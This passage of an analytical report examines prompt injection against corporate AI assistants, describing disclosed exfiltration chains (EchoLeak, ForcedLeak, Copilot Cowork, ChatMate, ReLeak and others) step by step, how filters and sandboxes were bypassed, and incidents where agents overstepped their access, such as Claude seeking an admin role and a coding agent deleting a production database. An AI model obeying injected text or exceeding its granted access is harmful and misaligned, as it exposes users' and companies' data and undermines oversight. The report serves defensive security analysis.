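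Willison approves of the mode because its limits do not rely on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He thinks the outbound route is by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. Limiting web requests would not be enough for the purchasing assistant, which sends data out by email. Network limits in several products have also failed because an allowed destination could receive stolen data.

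Least privilege limits the damage by restricting which tools the agent can use. In AgentDojo's simple version, the model reads only the user's request before choosing the tools it needs, and the system switches off the rest. Costa and colleagues found that this reduced successful attacks on the ordinary agent from 152 to 20. It does not stop attacks that use the same tools as the task, such as sending a different email from the one the user requested.

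The limits must also cover requests for more access. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the machine or network. It suits coding agents, which can do much of their work on a copy of the files. For agents that need passwords to outside services, Willison recommends credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. The purchasing assistant needs the real mailbox and contracts, so a sandbox would protect the company's other systems but not those two.

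### Human approval

Many of these designs refer difficult cases to a person. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that the person will stop every attack, but Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers suggests otherwise.

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding project set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

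Human review added little to the automatic check. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. It would also have interrupted the user at every step.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers had no stake in the project, and a buyer might check an email more carefully before it went out in their own name. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for office work, but the decline over a session probably applies there too.

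Ordinary users of Claude Code seem no more attentive. Anthropic says they approve 97 per cent of permission requests, although most of those are probably safe. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point turned the requests off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. But when Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time.

Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but together they suggest that people think harder about one plan than about 50 separate steps. Designs that fix the plan before reading outside text could therefore show the user the whole plan once, although the user would still not know what data the steps would carry.

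### Which protection a company can have now

Link checks, Lockdown Mode, narrow permissions and sandboxes are available now and take away relatively little functionality. They limit theft and damage, but a hijacked assistant can still misinform its user or misuse the access it has left. The stronger designs come from research papers that tested them on benchmarks. To use one, a company has to label its data and write a policy for every tool.

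In the 2026 tests, the strictest policies prevented agents from completing 45 to 60 per cent of the tasks they could otherwise complete. FORGE's origin policy prevented 25 per cent. The share of tasks a company would lose depends on its mix of work, since nearly half of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks depend on what the agent reads, but very few of its office tasks do.

The purchasing assistant could compare quotations and report to the buyer under almost any of these designs with little loss. It could also send routine replies to suppliers on file if the company kept the addresses up to date and restricted what the replies could contain. For these jobs, the risk that a hostile email will take over the assistant is fixable. The risk is structural if the buyer wants the assistant to negotiate freely by email, using confidential terms and acting on whatever suppliers write, because none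 of these designs can allow that work and also guarantee that a supplier will not misuse the assistant.

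## What flaws found in corporate assistants show

Security researchers regularly find ways past the protections in assistants that companies already use. They usually tell the vendor first and publish later, often once there is a fix. These disclosures show what had to go wrong before data could leak. Many concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams that can read the user's email, chats and files.

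### Destinations the software already trusted

In June 2025, the research team Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim did not have to open the message or follow a link. When Copilot retrieved the email while answering the user, the email's text could make the model collect confidential data and write it into a web address pointing to the attacker's server. Copilot could draw on material including emails, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams conversations, according to UNU's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier and a filter that redacts links.

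Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the team's objection that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. This is close to the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

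In 2025, the security firm Noma found ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for sales and marketing agents. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead forms, which companies put on their websites, store enquiries from possible customers. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, the form's description field accepts 42,000 characters, which leaves ample room for an attacker's instructions. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the model read the stored text and followed those instructions. Salesforce limited which domains could receive data, but one domain on its list had expired, so anyone who registered it could receive customer records.

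Noma reported the flaw on 28 July and Salesforce fixed it on 8 September, according to Nudge Security. Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for everything its agents send out. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes the company saying the list would stop malicious links arising "through potential prompt injection". Salesforce evidently expected that its agents might still follow hostile text and relied on the list to limit the damage.

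A list of permitted domains can fail to stop data theft even when every entry is up to date. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, as a research preview in January 2026. It ran code in a virtual machine, or simulated computer, that could reach only a few domains. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of property files and uploads a Word document posing as a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. Hidden text in the document makes Claude use the attacker's key to upload one of the property files to Anthropic's own servers, which the virtual machine was allowed to reach.

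Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Anthropic's domain was on the permitted list. The file went to the attacker's account at Anthropic. A domain name identifies the service that receives data, but not which of its customers can read it.

PromptArmor published its demonstration two days after Cowork launched. The researcher Johann Rehberger had found the underlying flaw before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says that Anthropic acknowledged the flaw but did not fix it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic began updating the virtual machine to restrict file access after the Cowork demonstration. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small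 model, but a malicious integration guide made the much stronger Opus 4.5 leak customer records in the same way.

### Messages to the user's own inbox

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent with access to nearly everything the user can open in Microsoft 365. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which the firm published in May 2026, sets out an attack in these steps:

1. The user uploads a skill found online. Five of its 81 lines are malicious.
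2. The user asks for a review of the week's work, which triggers the skill.
3. The agent obtains download links for recent files. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without signing in.
4. The agent sends the user a Teams message containing images, with the download links written into the images' web addresses.
5. The user opens the message. Teams requests the images, and the attacker's server receives the links.

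According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that the agent did not ask when the only recipient was the user. Even a message sent only to the user could leak a file, because it could load images from external servers.

The attack worked in five trials out of five, which implies a true success rate of at least 55 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That estimate applies only to this injection in this set-up, and PromptArmor chose to publish the attack because it worked. Still, the success rate is far above the low rates that Anthropic's models achieve on benchmarks, and the attack also worked with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7, the stronger model, leaked more files than the automatic setting because it searched more thoroughly.

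The difference probably arises because a skill is supposed to contain instructions. Even a model that perfectly separated the user's instructions from outside data might follow a malicious skill, because the user had placed the skill among the trusted instructions. PromptArmor gives a related warning about untrusted data in a trusted context.

PromptArmor treats this as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug. The danger comes from connecting capabilities that are harmless alone. PromptArmor reports no fix from Microsoft. Administrators can block the download links, but people can then view the files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel. Requiring approval for every message would restrict users less, but it wouldn't work for scheduled tasks, where no one is present to approve messages, and a weekly review is the sort of task people would schedule.

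### Sandboxes with a way out

In the ChatMate attack, researchers at Rubrik, a data security company, hid white text in a Word document. When an employee uploaded the document, Copilot ran the attacker's code in its sandbox, which had no internet access. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) reports that the code then gained higher privileges and used an unrelated flaw in the cloud infrastructure to reach the server underneath, which did have internet access. From there, the attacker could send prompts to the victim's live session and read the answers. SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker may also have been able to reach files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

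The unrelated flaw was a path traversal, an old type of bug in which a program accepts a file path that leads outside the folder it is meant to stay in. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese report of a briefing by Rubrik, says the flaw was in the software that runs isolated programs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Rubrik reported it in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April, catalogued it as CVE-2026-32193 and paid a $48,000 reward. Ori Lahav, one of the researchers, said that a sandbox for AI is in principle the same as older containment systems, and that this one failed because it exposed more than it needed to.

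PromptArmor found another escape in Copilot Cowork. The agent's sandbox could not reach the internet, but a service outside it copied files in and out and would fetch a file from any web address it received. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how a script could use this service to collect commands from an attacker and send back the results. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack, because programs already running in the background kept going. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with the problem.

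This example is weaker evidence about prompt injection, because the malicious script came with a skill that the user had chosen to run. A conventional program that ran strangers' scripts would have had the same problem. But the agent gave the script access to the user's email, SharePoint files and chat history.

Sandbox flaws have also appeared outside Microsoft. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported an unnoticed connection from ChatGPT's isolated code environment to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files through this connection.

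### Three more chains in Copilot

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot by researchers at Cato Networks, a security company. All three started with an email containing hidden instructions, which Copilot picked up from the inbox while working on an ordinary request. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a Russian summary of the research, describes three outbound routes:

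- Copilot put the data in the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, relayed the request to the attacker.
- Copilot saved a file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's own background software then followed the link, one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although the user had never opened the file.
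- Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to the attacker's server. According to Microsoft's documentation, the code environment blocked outbound traffic.

Cato reported the attacks between 29 July and 20 August. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates the patches to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and says Cato knows of no real attacks that used the flaws.

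ReLeak shows that more than a year after the EchoLeak patch, an unread email from outside the company could still direct Copilot to internal data. It is also the second case, after Copilot Cowork's exception for the user's own messages, in which a product did not behave as Microsoft documented. A company that relied on that documentation to estimate its worst-case loss would have underestimated the number of ways data could leave.

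### The injection and the ordinary bug

Most of these attacks combine an injection, which gets the model to act on an outsider's text, with an ordinary software bug that lets the data out. For example, in SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis disclosed in June 2026, a victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated part of that address as a request to search the mailbox and put what it found in the address of an image.

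The rest of the chain relied on two kinds of bug that web developers have dealt with for years. Copilot's page briefly displayed the image before a filter could remove it. The browser was blocked from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it could contact Bing, whose image search passed the request on. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

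In IT-Administrator's *Copilot verriet alles per Linkklick*, Varonis researcher Dolev Taler says that each weakness was manageable alone, but that the AI component let attackers combine bugs they could not previously have exploited together.

| Chain | Entry point | Access used | Outbound route | Vendor's response | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Email, files, chats | Web address containing the data | Server-side patch, May 2025 | Copilot still acted on hostile email in 2026 |
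| ForcedLeak | Website form | Customer records | Expired domain on the allowlist | Domain recovered and trusted addresses enforced, September 2025 | Agents still read strangers' enquiries |
| Claude Cowork | Uploaded document | Connected folder | Attacker's account at Anthropic | Updates to the virtual machine, from January 2026 | Claude still reads uploaded files |
| Copilot Cowork | Uploaded skill | Nearly all the user's files | Images in messages to the user | No fix at disclosure, May 2026 | Blocking downloads limits normal work |
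| ChatMate | Uploaded document | The user's Copilot session | Server beneath the sandbox | Path traversal patch, April 2026 | Copilot still reads documents and runs code |
| SearchLeak | Link the user clicks | Mailbox, calendar, files | Bing's image search | Patch, 2026 | Bing appeared again in ReLeak |
| ReLeak | Unread email | Email, chats, files | Bing, a saved file, the code sandbox | Three patches, September to November 2026 | Copilot still works from outsiders' email |

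Many of the ordinary bugs resemble the confused deputy problem. Bing fetched an address for a browser that could not reach it, and the file service did the same for a sandboxed script. The protections checked only the first place the data went. OpenAI's check of exact web addresses is meant to prevent such failures.

The results of the patch test differ for the two parts. Salesforce could recover its domain and Microsoft could correct a file path, but neither repair prevents a model from following a stranger's instructions. Vendors also defend against injection, as Microsoft does with its classifier, but these defences reduce the success rate of attacks without stopping them all.

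TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail. Manus caught their first malicious email and warned the user. The researchers then disguised a harmless piece of code in an unusual encoding, and Manus decoded and ran it before giving a warning. Salt Labs says the attack no longer works, but also that Manus had started to follow the first email before the safeguard stopped it.

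Both parts recur in other companies' products. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists flaws that Rehberger published on successive days in August 2025. Anthropic's tool for reading files checked only the start of a folder's path, the code editor Cursor could load images from outside addresses in its diagrams, and the coding agent Amp could change its own settings. These were different mistakes by different companies. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) had already called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks on a dozen products.

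The best way to separate these cases is by how much usefulness a fix would remove. Recovering an expired domain or fixing a path traversal takes away nothing that customers want. Preventing Claude from uploading files to other people's Anthropic accounts would inconvenience very few users. Copilot Cowork is harder to fix without losing something useful, because its file links, message images and unattended tasks are all features. Stopping an assistant from reading outside email would remove much of the reason for having it.

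### How vendors classify the reports

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability, and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. EchoLeak's official description was "AI command injection". Microsoft filed a later Copilot flaw under the general category for command injection, which covers programs that fail to neutralise special elements in a command (GCVE vulnerability database, 2026).

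That category fits SQL injection, but an email that misleads Copilot may contain only ordinary sentences and no special elements. The label therefore suggests a type of fix that does not exist for the injection, though it may exist for the bug that let the data out. With ChatMate, the CVE covers the path traversal in Azure, so someone searching the catalogue for flaws in AI assistants could easily miss it.

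Anthropic treated the Claude Cowork flaw as a known risk. It told users to avoid granting access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that it isn't fair to ask this of people who aren't programmers. The advice was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic promoting Cowork as a way to organise desktop files.

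The exception in Copilot Cowork is closer to intended behaviour. Microsoft's software sent messages to the user without approval, and users had no setting to change this. PromptArmor published the attack as a warning about the design, but reported a separate hole in the sandbox to Microsoft as a vulnerability. Both could be used to steal the same files, but a count of CVEs would leave out the design risk, which matters more for the structural view.

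Vendors made most of these fixes on their own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This protects everyone at once, unlike a patch that each company has to apply. But customers also have no patch to inspect, so they have to trust the vendor that the fix works.

### Two readings of the same chains

The incidental reading holds that the attacks needed an ordinary bug to succeed. If Salesforce had renewed its domain or Azure had checked the file path, the model would still have followed the attacker's text, but the data would not have left by that route. Programmers know how to prevent such bugs. Lahav's explanation of the failed sandbox supports this reading, because unnecessary exposure in a system can be reduced.

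However, the attack also required the injection. If the model had not acted on the stranger's text, the expired domain would have been harmless. Fixing either flaw would have stopped the attack, so the bug was not the cause merely because it was necessary. A better question is which of the two kinds of flaw a vendor can eliminate entirely.

The structural reading is that injection remains possible and attackers keep finding new bugs to pair it with. Copilot's history since EchoLeak fits this reading. Lahav takes this view of the larger problem, although his diagnosis of the sandbox is conventional. He says that the three elements of the lethal trifecta make an assistant useful, and that all three are expanding. Each new connection also adds software that may fetch an address, display an image or copy a file, so the number of possible pairings grows with access.

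Those who consider the risk incidental can reply that vendors have been fixing bugs one at a time when they could remove whole classes of them. Salesforce's rule, for example, covers every untrusted address an agent might produce, whatever the injection. After SearchLeak, another team found a route through the same Bing service, which suggests an incomplete repair more than an unavoidable flaw.

The attack chains that depend on a conventional bug fit both the structural and the fixable explanation. The attack through Copilot Cowork's messages to the user fits the structural one better, because it mostly used features working as designed. But Microsoft could block outside images in messages the agent writes, and most users would hardly notice. The case shows that an attack chain doesn't need a conventional bug, but it doesn't rule out a practical fix.

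### What would tell the readings apart

If the weakness is incidental, new exploit chains in an established product should become rarer and less severe as the vendor fixes bugs. If it is structural, researchers should keep finding them at about the same rate for the same effort, and the chains should become more serious as the product gains access. Published reports are a poor measure of either trend.

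Researchers rarely publish failed attacks on assistants, so nobody can calculate the share of attempts that worked. Many of the teams also sell protection against the problem they describe. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform when it disclosed ForcedLeak. Vendors confirmed and fixed most of the reported flaws, so this commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, but it does affect which products get attention. Copilot appears so often here partly because many large companies use it and Microsoft pays for reports of flaws.

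A rise in the number of CVEs might mean only that Microsoft now lists flaws it once fixed quietly. In May 2026, Microsoft published three critical Copilot flaws that it had already fixed on its own servers. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) connects their publication to an initiative to be more open about flaws in cloud services.

Severity scores have a similar problem. STAR Labs' *Microsoft Copilot* (2026), *M365 Copilot* (2026) and *Copilot Chat (Microsoft Edge)* (2026) are catalogue entries for flaws from March, May and June. Each gives a score of 7.5, well below EchoLeak's 9.3. But the score depends partly on whether the assessor thinks a flaw affects systems beyond the vulnerable component. All three entries record that it does not. Changing only that answer would raise the score to 8.6, and the answer is debatable for an assistant connected to a whole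 company's files. Microsoft rates all three flaws "Critical", its highest level.

Repairs have not clearly become faster either. Salesforce took 42 days to fix ForcedLeak, and Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. In 2026, Microsoft needed 56 days for the Copilot Cowork sandbox and between 87 and 109 days for the last of the ReLeak flaws. It took longer to fix CoSnitch, which UNU describes as a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot that could reach connected Gmail, Google Drive and calendar accounts. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) dates the patch to August 2026.

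A better measure would be how often independent teams find the same flaw. If one team finds *a* chains in a product, another finds *b*, and *m* are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*

If two teams find ten chains each and five are the same, the product has about 20 in total, and the vendor can hope to fix nearly all of them. If only one is the same, there are about 100. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all chains are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the estimate is usually too low. The vendor would also have to repeat the estimate after each major release, because new connections add new chains.

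Some rediscoveries are already public. Willison notes that another researcher, Elad Beber, independently reported the faulty path check in Anthropic's file tool, and both Varonis and Cato found a route through Bing. Two cases across different products are far too few for an estimate. Microsoft and Anthropic could make one from the duplicate reports their security teams receive, but those reports are private.

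Risk can also be measured by how much damage each attack does. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a researcher's notes on a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, claims that attacks on workplace assistants had become far more damaging within a year because agents could now take actions. This is plausible, since a tool that can send messages adds ways to cause harm, but the claim is based on demonstrations by people looking for dramatic results.

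None of these demonstrations is a breach. Cato knew of no criminal use of ReLeak, and the three STAR Labs entries list their flaws as not exploited. The OECD monitor that lists CoSnitch covers hazards as well as incidents, so its entry doesn't mean anyone lost data. But criminals don't report their own discoveries, and ChatMate would have shown the victim only a harmless answer about the uploaded document. The lack of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if victims quickly noticed them.

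## What incidents and usage data from companies show

Demonstrations such as EchoLeak prove that an attack can work, but they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Evidence of those failures comes from searches of the web for real injections, companies that have suffered losses, and firms that monitor how employees use agents. It covers over-sharing and error as well as hijacking.

### Injections on the public web

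In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google first looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI", then used its Gemini model to pick out passages that didn't fit the rest of the page, and people checked the results. Most of the phrases appeared in harmless text, such as articles about prompt injection.

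Few of the real injections were serious attacks. Some were pranks meant to change an assistant's tone. Others were meant to make assistants recommend a business or to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a few injections aimed at stealing data and others meant to delete all the files on the user's machine. It judged these crude and saw little sign of the techniques security researchers had published in 2025.

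Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year, but three months is a short period, and Google doesn't give the counts behind the percentage. The monthly snapshots also vary in size, so a larger snapshot could explain part of the rise unless Google adjusted for this.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Using 3,963 phrases and manual checks, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages were on only 285 hosts.

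Many of these injections came from website owners who wanted to resist AI crawlers. After adding results from two other search services, Khodayari and colleagues had about 15,400 injections. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's data, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. The most common wording told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. In the Common Crawl data, only 220 injections, or 1.8 per cent, were in comments or similar posts by a site's users, so people seldom seem to plant injections of this recognisable kind on other people's sites.

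The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages supplied in four formats. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8 per cent of the time when the page had been reduced to plain text. When the format kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

Both studies probably missed the more dangerous attacks, because they searched for known phrases. The false supplier's "processing rule" in the purchasing example contains no such phrase, nor do many of the texts that won the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. Neither study covered email, which is the easiest way for an outsider to reach the purchasing assistant.

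### Criminal use and confirmed losses

Some criminals are now preparing to deliver prompt injections by email. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 article by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools sold in closed forums from about $150 a month that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. One sample PDF looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but includes an instruction to send all Excel files to an outside address. Calendar invitations may work best against workplace agents, because an invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would then read the injection.

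Proofpoint had not seen criminals use these methods regularly or on a large scale. It speculates that they have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. If so, the small number of attacks reflects criminals' choices and is little evidence of how well agents would resist. Steve Wilson, a security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs, has also seen no evidence that email injection has become a routine, large-scale technique.

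Criminals have also planted malicious skills, the instruction files that PromptArmor used against Copilot Cowork. The security firm ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories and found thousands that were outright malicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). The count doesn't show how many companies installed them.

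Few losses from hijacked agents have been confirmed. The clearest corporate case is from Cline, which makes a coding agent. According to the company's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), an intruder used a compromised publishing token on 17 February 2026 to release an altered version of Cline's program on npm, a site that distributes JavaScript software. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the machine of anyone who downloaded it.

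*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to the title of a bug report on GitHub. Cline used an AI bot to sort these reports, and the bot carried out an instruction in the title. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads over eight hours. Fewer people may have been affected than the headline suggests, since one person or automated system can download a program several times.

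How the intruder got from the bot to the token is less certain. One report in the AI Incident Database names cache poisoning as the suspected method, in which an attacker plants altered files in temporary storage that a more privileged process later uses. If that is right, a worst-case estimate based only on the bot's own permissions would have missed the publishing token.

The researcher Adnan Khan had published a description of the flaw eight days before the attack, after getting no response from Cline. He says he tested it only on a copy of the project. The intruder may have learned the method from him.

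In the other loss, described in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok, xAI's chatbot, decoded the message. Bankrbot, an agent connected to a cryptocurrency wallet, treated the decoded text as a valid command and transferred tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. About 80 per cent of the money was returned after holders of the token identified the attacker, according to Giskard (2026), an AI testing company.

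Grok only translated the message, so training it to resist injections might not have helped. The more basic mistake was letting Grok's output authorise a payment. This made Bankrbot a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Ordinary code that required the wallet owner's approval would have blocked the transfer.

Neither case involved an office assistant that leaked files after reading a hostile email, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak and ReLeak demonstrations.

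### Files that employees could already open

A TikTok sketch from December 2026 shows what over-sharing could look like. An employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February.

Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, says that similar things happen. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), he says the firm has seen "many cases" in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access to it. "Many" is vague, and Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if companies worry about this problem.

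Microsoft says that Copilot shows users only company data they already have permission to view, but those permissions can be too broad. Someone may have shared a site with the whole company or created a public link, or nobody may have reviewed a group's access for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot.

These errors did little harm while nobody found the files. Suppose the trainee at the manufacturer can open 200,000 files, including 20 that were shared with them by mistake. At one file a minute, reading them all would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Bargury says companies relied on the effort involved to put off curious employees, whereas agents don't get tired or frustrated.

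An ordinary search box had already made the secret easier to find, but the trainee still had to think of searching for it. An agent can find a secret while doing another task, so a permission error can expose it to an employee who would never have looked for it. Brenda, for example, wanted help with her goals, and the restructuring plan was relevant to them.

The same errors make hijacking more damaging, because an outsider who takes over the trainee's assistant can reach those 20 files too.

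Correcting the permissions would remove only access that employees were never meant to have, so this weakness is incidental by the definition used here. Microsoft publishes a plan for correcting them. Bargury is sceptical of relying on this, which People Matters quotes him as comparing to "a game of Whac-a-Mole". He recommends assuming that agents will find sensitive data and concentrating on detecting quickly when they do, which is the kind of service that Zenity sells. Detection is a sensible second layer, but an alert about Brenda's conversation would arrive after she had learned about her job.

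Labels can also fail. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies that companies had set to prevent this. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the error didn't expose anything those users couldn't already read.

Microsoft says it has dealt with the error, and the repair removed no function that users were supposed to have. The designs based on information-flow control could still fail in the same way. These companies had labelled their emails and written a policy, but the protection failed because Microsoft's code did not apply the policy everywhere.

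### Mistakes without an attacker

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, which provides software for car rental businesses. According to Aviatrix, a cloud security vendor, the agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the code editor Cursor and doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to solve the problem by sending a destructive command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. In nine seconds the command removed the live data and all the backups stored at the same level. The outage lasted 30 hours.

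Opus 4.6 had resisted every injection attempt in Anthropic's coding tests, according to figures from VentureBeat. That resistance didn't help here because the agent chose a bad solution to an ordinary problem without any injection.

The agent's access made the mistake damaging. Railway carried out the command, so the credential used must have allowed live data to be deleted. A credential that worked only in the staging environment would have blocked the command and still let the agent do its task. A backup that the same command couldn't reach would have shortened the outage. A person would have had to review the command before it ran, since nine seconds is too short for anyone to notice and intervene.

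Errors can also go unnoticed for much longer. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed at an unnamed firm. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file with the access token it needed, but the file also held production passwords and credentials for a human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time.

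When the file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, the settings that programs read when they run, and exposed more passwords. It then reported the leak and recommended replacing the passwords. The AI service that received them was presumably the one that ran the model, and there was no confirmation that anyone stole or misused them. Giving the assistant a file with only the one token would have prevented most of the exposure.

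NordLayer also saw an employee use an assistant to get around a restriction. The company's official connection did not let the assistant read pages in Confluence, a system for internal documents. The employee asked whether a new API token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer says agents don't know a company's rules because nobody trained them as employees. But the employee suggested this workaround, and the company let employees create tokens that bypassed the restriction. The assistant made the gap easier to find and use, as agents also do with old file permissions.

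### Agents that run on employees' credentials

Cases like these depend on what access companies give their agents. Nudge Security, which sells software for finding and managing the applications employees use, published anonymised customer data in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it*, the median organisation with at least one agent had seven, and about 44 per cent had more than ten. More than half of these organisations had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own permission settings.

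These figures leave out organisations with no agents, so a typical company may have fewer than seven. Nudge's customers also chose to buy a tool for monitoring applications, so they may not resemble other companies. But observed connections are better evidence than a manager's survey answer, because the manager may not know that the agents exist.

Many of the agents used the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built them. If a sales manager builds an agent in the company's customer database, the agent can reach everything the manager can, and it may keep that access after the manager moves to another job. This is convenient to set up, but it gives the agent the access needed for the manager's whole job when it may need only one list of customers.

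Monitoring these agents is also difficult. They run inside cloud services, so security software on the employee's laptop doesn't detect them. Data passes directly from one service to another, so tools that inspect the company's network miss it. The logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name, as South warned.

Help Net Security adds that OAuth grants last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. Attackers exploited such grants in the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach. They stole the OAuth tokens that gave Drift, an AI chat tool, access to its customers' systems, and used them to take data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies.

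On this account, the attackers bypassed the model and used its credentials, so even a model immune to prompt injection would not have protected those customers. The damage still grew with access. Each company that connected its Salesforce account added to the data a single theft could reach, and a token that could read more records exposed more of them.

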